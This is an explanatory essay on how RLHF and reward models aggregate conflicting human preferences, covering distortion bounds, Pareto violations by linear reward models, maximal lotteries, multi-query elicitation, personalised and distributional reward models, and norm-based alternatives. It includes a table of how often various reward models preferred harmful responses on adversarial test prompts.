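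Gölz and colleagues make a more favourable assumption, that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula and so chooses almost at random when little is at stake. The percentages then carry some information about strength of feeling. The researchers use distortion to measure how much utility a training method can still lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

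Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how strongly choices depend on them. With β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time, but picks one worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62 per cent of the time. Suppose 20 per cent of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80 per cent value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. That response then wins about half of its comparisons (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50), as does every other response. Its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for the rest, but the comparison data do not reflect this difference.

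In general, if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. RLHF's worst case is higher than this, though at most the square of it, about 6.4, if the chatbot can move freely away from its earlier version.

If the chatbot has to stay close to its earlier version, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters often see a response, C, that the chatbot hardly ever writes. The scores of A and B then depend mostly on how each does against C, so training moves the chatbot between A and B based mostly on those comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the responses being compared come from the chatbot's earlier version.

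These are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to typical losses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares utilitarian and RLHF outcomes on datasets of people's preferences, and reports a relative welfare loss of 26 per cent on one of them, Community Alignment. That suggests the problem also occurs outside contrived examples, but the estimate comes from a dataset and doesn't measure how a deployed chatbot affects its users.

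### A unanimous preference reversed

The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, so a reward model that can give every response any score won't either. But real reward models also have to score responses that nobody has rated, so they calculate scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of known features. They proved that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, or with any of a broad family of similar methods, can violate the Pareto condition.

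Here is a version of their example with two features, criticism and advice. Six responses form three nearly identical pairs.

| Response | Criticism | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 3 | 1 |
| Harsh, variant | 2.98 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate, variant | 1.98 | 1 |
| Mild | 1 | 0 |
| Mild, variant | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Sixty per cent of raters like criticism (weight 1) and like advice more (weight 4). The other 40 per cent dislike criticism (weight −1) and don't care about advice. Everyone prefers the mild variant to the mild response, the majority because it contains more advice and the minority because it contains less criticism.

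The best fit gives criticism a weight of about 0.26 and advice only about 0.02, so the mild variant scores about 0.005 lower than the mild response. The same two weights have to fit all 15 pairs, and the larger differences between harsh, moderate and mild responses affect the fit most. Misranking the unanimous pair barely worsens the fit because its two responses are so similar.

The result also goes against the majority, since 60 per cent of raters share a complete ranking that the model could have reproduced. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures by following the Copeland ranking as closely as the features allow, without ever reversing a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents it as obvious that the final ranking should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. The requirement to follow unanimous preferences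 is hard to dispute, but the requirement to follow the majority is less obvious in Tess's case, where it would give 49 per cent of raters the response they like least.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that unanimity can also fail in more complex reward models. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They show that a unanimous preference can lose, but not how often this happens in a deployed chatbot.

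### Lotteries instead of scores

A single score for each response always produces a ranking, even when the majority's preferences form a cycle. One alternative is a maximal lottery, which picks a response at random using probabilities that no other set of probabilities beats in a majority comparison. If May's three partners were responses and his criteria were three equal groups of raters, the maximal lottery would pick each response a third of the time. Tess's case has no cycle, so the lottery always picks A.

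Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole chatbot. It trains the chatbot in a game against alternative versions to find one that raters prefer to any other at least half the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is the lowest any method can achieve, about 2.5 when β is 5. This holds even if the chatbot has to stay close to its earlier version, and no matter how the developers sample comparisons.

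This is an advantage over RLHF, but it depends on people choosing almost at random when they care little about which response they get. If Tess's first group always picks A over B, despite valuing them at 10 and 9, a maximal lottery selects A, which has an average utility of 5.1, when B would have averaged 9.5. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result of a maximal lottery, but near-copies can.

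### Asking each rater twice

When raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may form two camps that strongly dislike each other's favourite. A planner who cares about inequality needs to know which. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) again assumes that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and lets the developers choose which comparisons to ask about. Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to determine how unequally utility is spread.

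Two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. If the people who prefer the blunter response in one pair also tend to prefer the blunter one in another, there are probably two camps. One comparison is enough if raters can also indicate that their preference is strong. This improvement would take little work, since developers would mainly have to record which answers came from the same person, which datasets typically leave out.

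The claim about average utility is compatible with the proof that choices can't always reveal it, because Ge and colleagues assume that every rater's list of weights has the same overall magnitude. This assumption is an interpersonal comparison, like the common scale in relative utilitarianism, and it rules out people who care more than others about everything.

Developers can also choose whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses welfare weights for different groups to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget.

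### Separate models and ranges of scores

Developers could also train a separate reward model for each group of raters. The chatbot could then show Tess several responses, ask which style she prefers, or pick a model at random. This works well for feedback on a story, because one user's answer needn't affect anyone else. It works less well for deciding whether to help someone make a weapon, because the answer affects other people. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalised models can narrow what users read and reinforce their existing views.

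Training a separate reward model for each person requires a lot of data from that person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found that such models become unstable when feedback is sparse, and that a few representative reward models could achieve higher welfare. The paper studied robots, so the results may differ for chatbots.

Siththaranjan and colleagues kept a single model but had it estimate a range of scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which half the choices favored the more helpful response and half favored the less harmful one. They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots to check how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one.

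| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Identifies the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement in the last row comes from ranking responses by the low end of their range, because the same model ranked the harmful response higher 32.1 per cent of the time when it used the average. Ranking by the low end gives each criterion something close to a veto. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

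Raters could also talk to each other. Halpern and colleagues mention AI mediators, such as the Habermas machine, that help groups find shared positions. Tess's raters might discover that the 49 per cent object to A's tone rather than its honesty, and agree on a new response that lists every fault kindly. If they still disagree, they will need a way to decide.

### Norms that people could agree on

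*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects aggregate preferences as an aim. It argues that the preferences developers collect may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that raters can gain by misreporting them. Raters are also sometimes asked only which response is less harmful, but the reward model is trained on their answers as if they were overall preferences. Finally, people want different things from different systems, so a single ranking for all systems is a poor goal.

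The proposed alternative gives each system norms that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it could agree to. Tess's raters might accept that a writing tutor should point out the main faults in a story without humiliating its author, even if some of them would prefer a harsher or gentler tutor for themselves. They might want a different norm for a chatbot that keeps lonely people company.

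This proposal deals well with malicious preferences because a norm, unlike a vote, can exclude them in advance. It also treats the 49 per cent as people the company owes a justification, rather than as errors in the data. But it helps less when negotiations fail. If every party can veto a new norm, the company's existing practice stays in place, just as the pizza committee kept whichever topping it already had. If they can't, they may well have to settle their disagreement by a vote.

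### The case for aggregation

A chatbot has to give Tess an answer, so declining to combine the raters' preferences only leaves the choice to someone else. Combining them also works well on many tasks. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, except for some unusual distributions, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. These assumptions are reasonable approximations when raters make random mistakes about which summary is clearer, but not when a particular response divides them into camps.

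Even where raters disagree, developers could reasonably choose the Borda count for some purposes. It gives Tess response B, which everyone ranks first or second, while majority rule would give her the response that nearly half the raters rank last. Critics say the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones. It also gives relatively little weight to extreme utilities, which limits the influence of fanatics but hurts the students who badly need to hear about Pell Grants. The rule is harder to defend when developers adopt it without noticing and let accidents of sampling decide between A and B.

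Norms don't remove the need for aggregation either. Some developers train chatbots on a "constitution", a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list is made by combining people's views, and that someone must use discretion when its principles conflict. For example, a constitution may require the chatbot to be honest and kind without specifying how to balance the two when it answers Tess.
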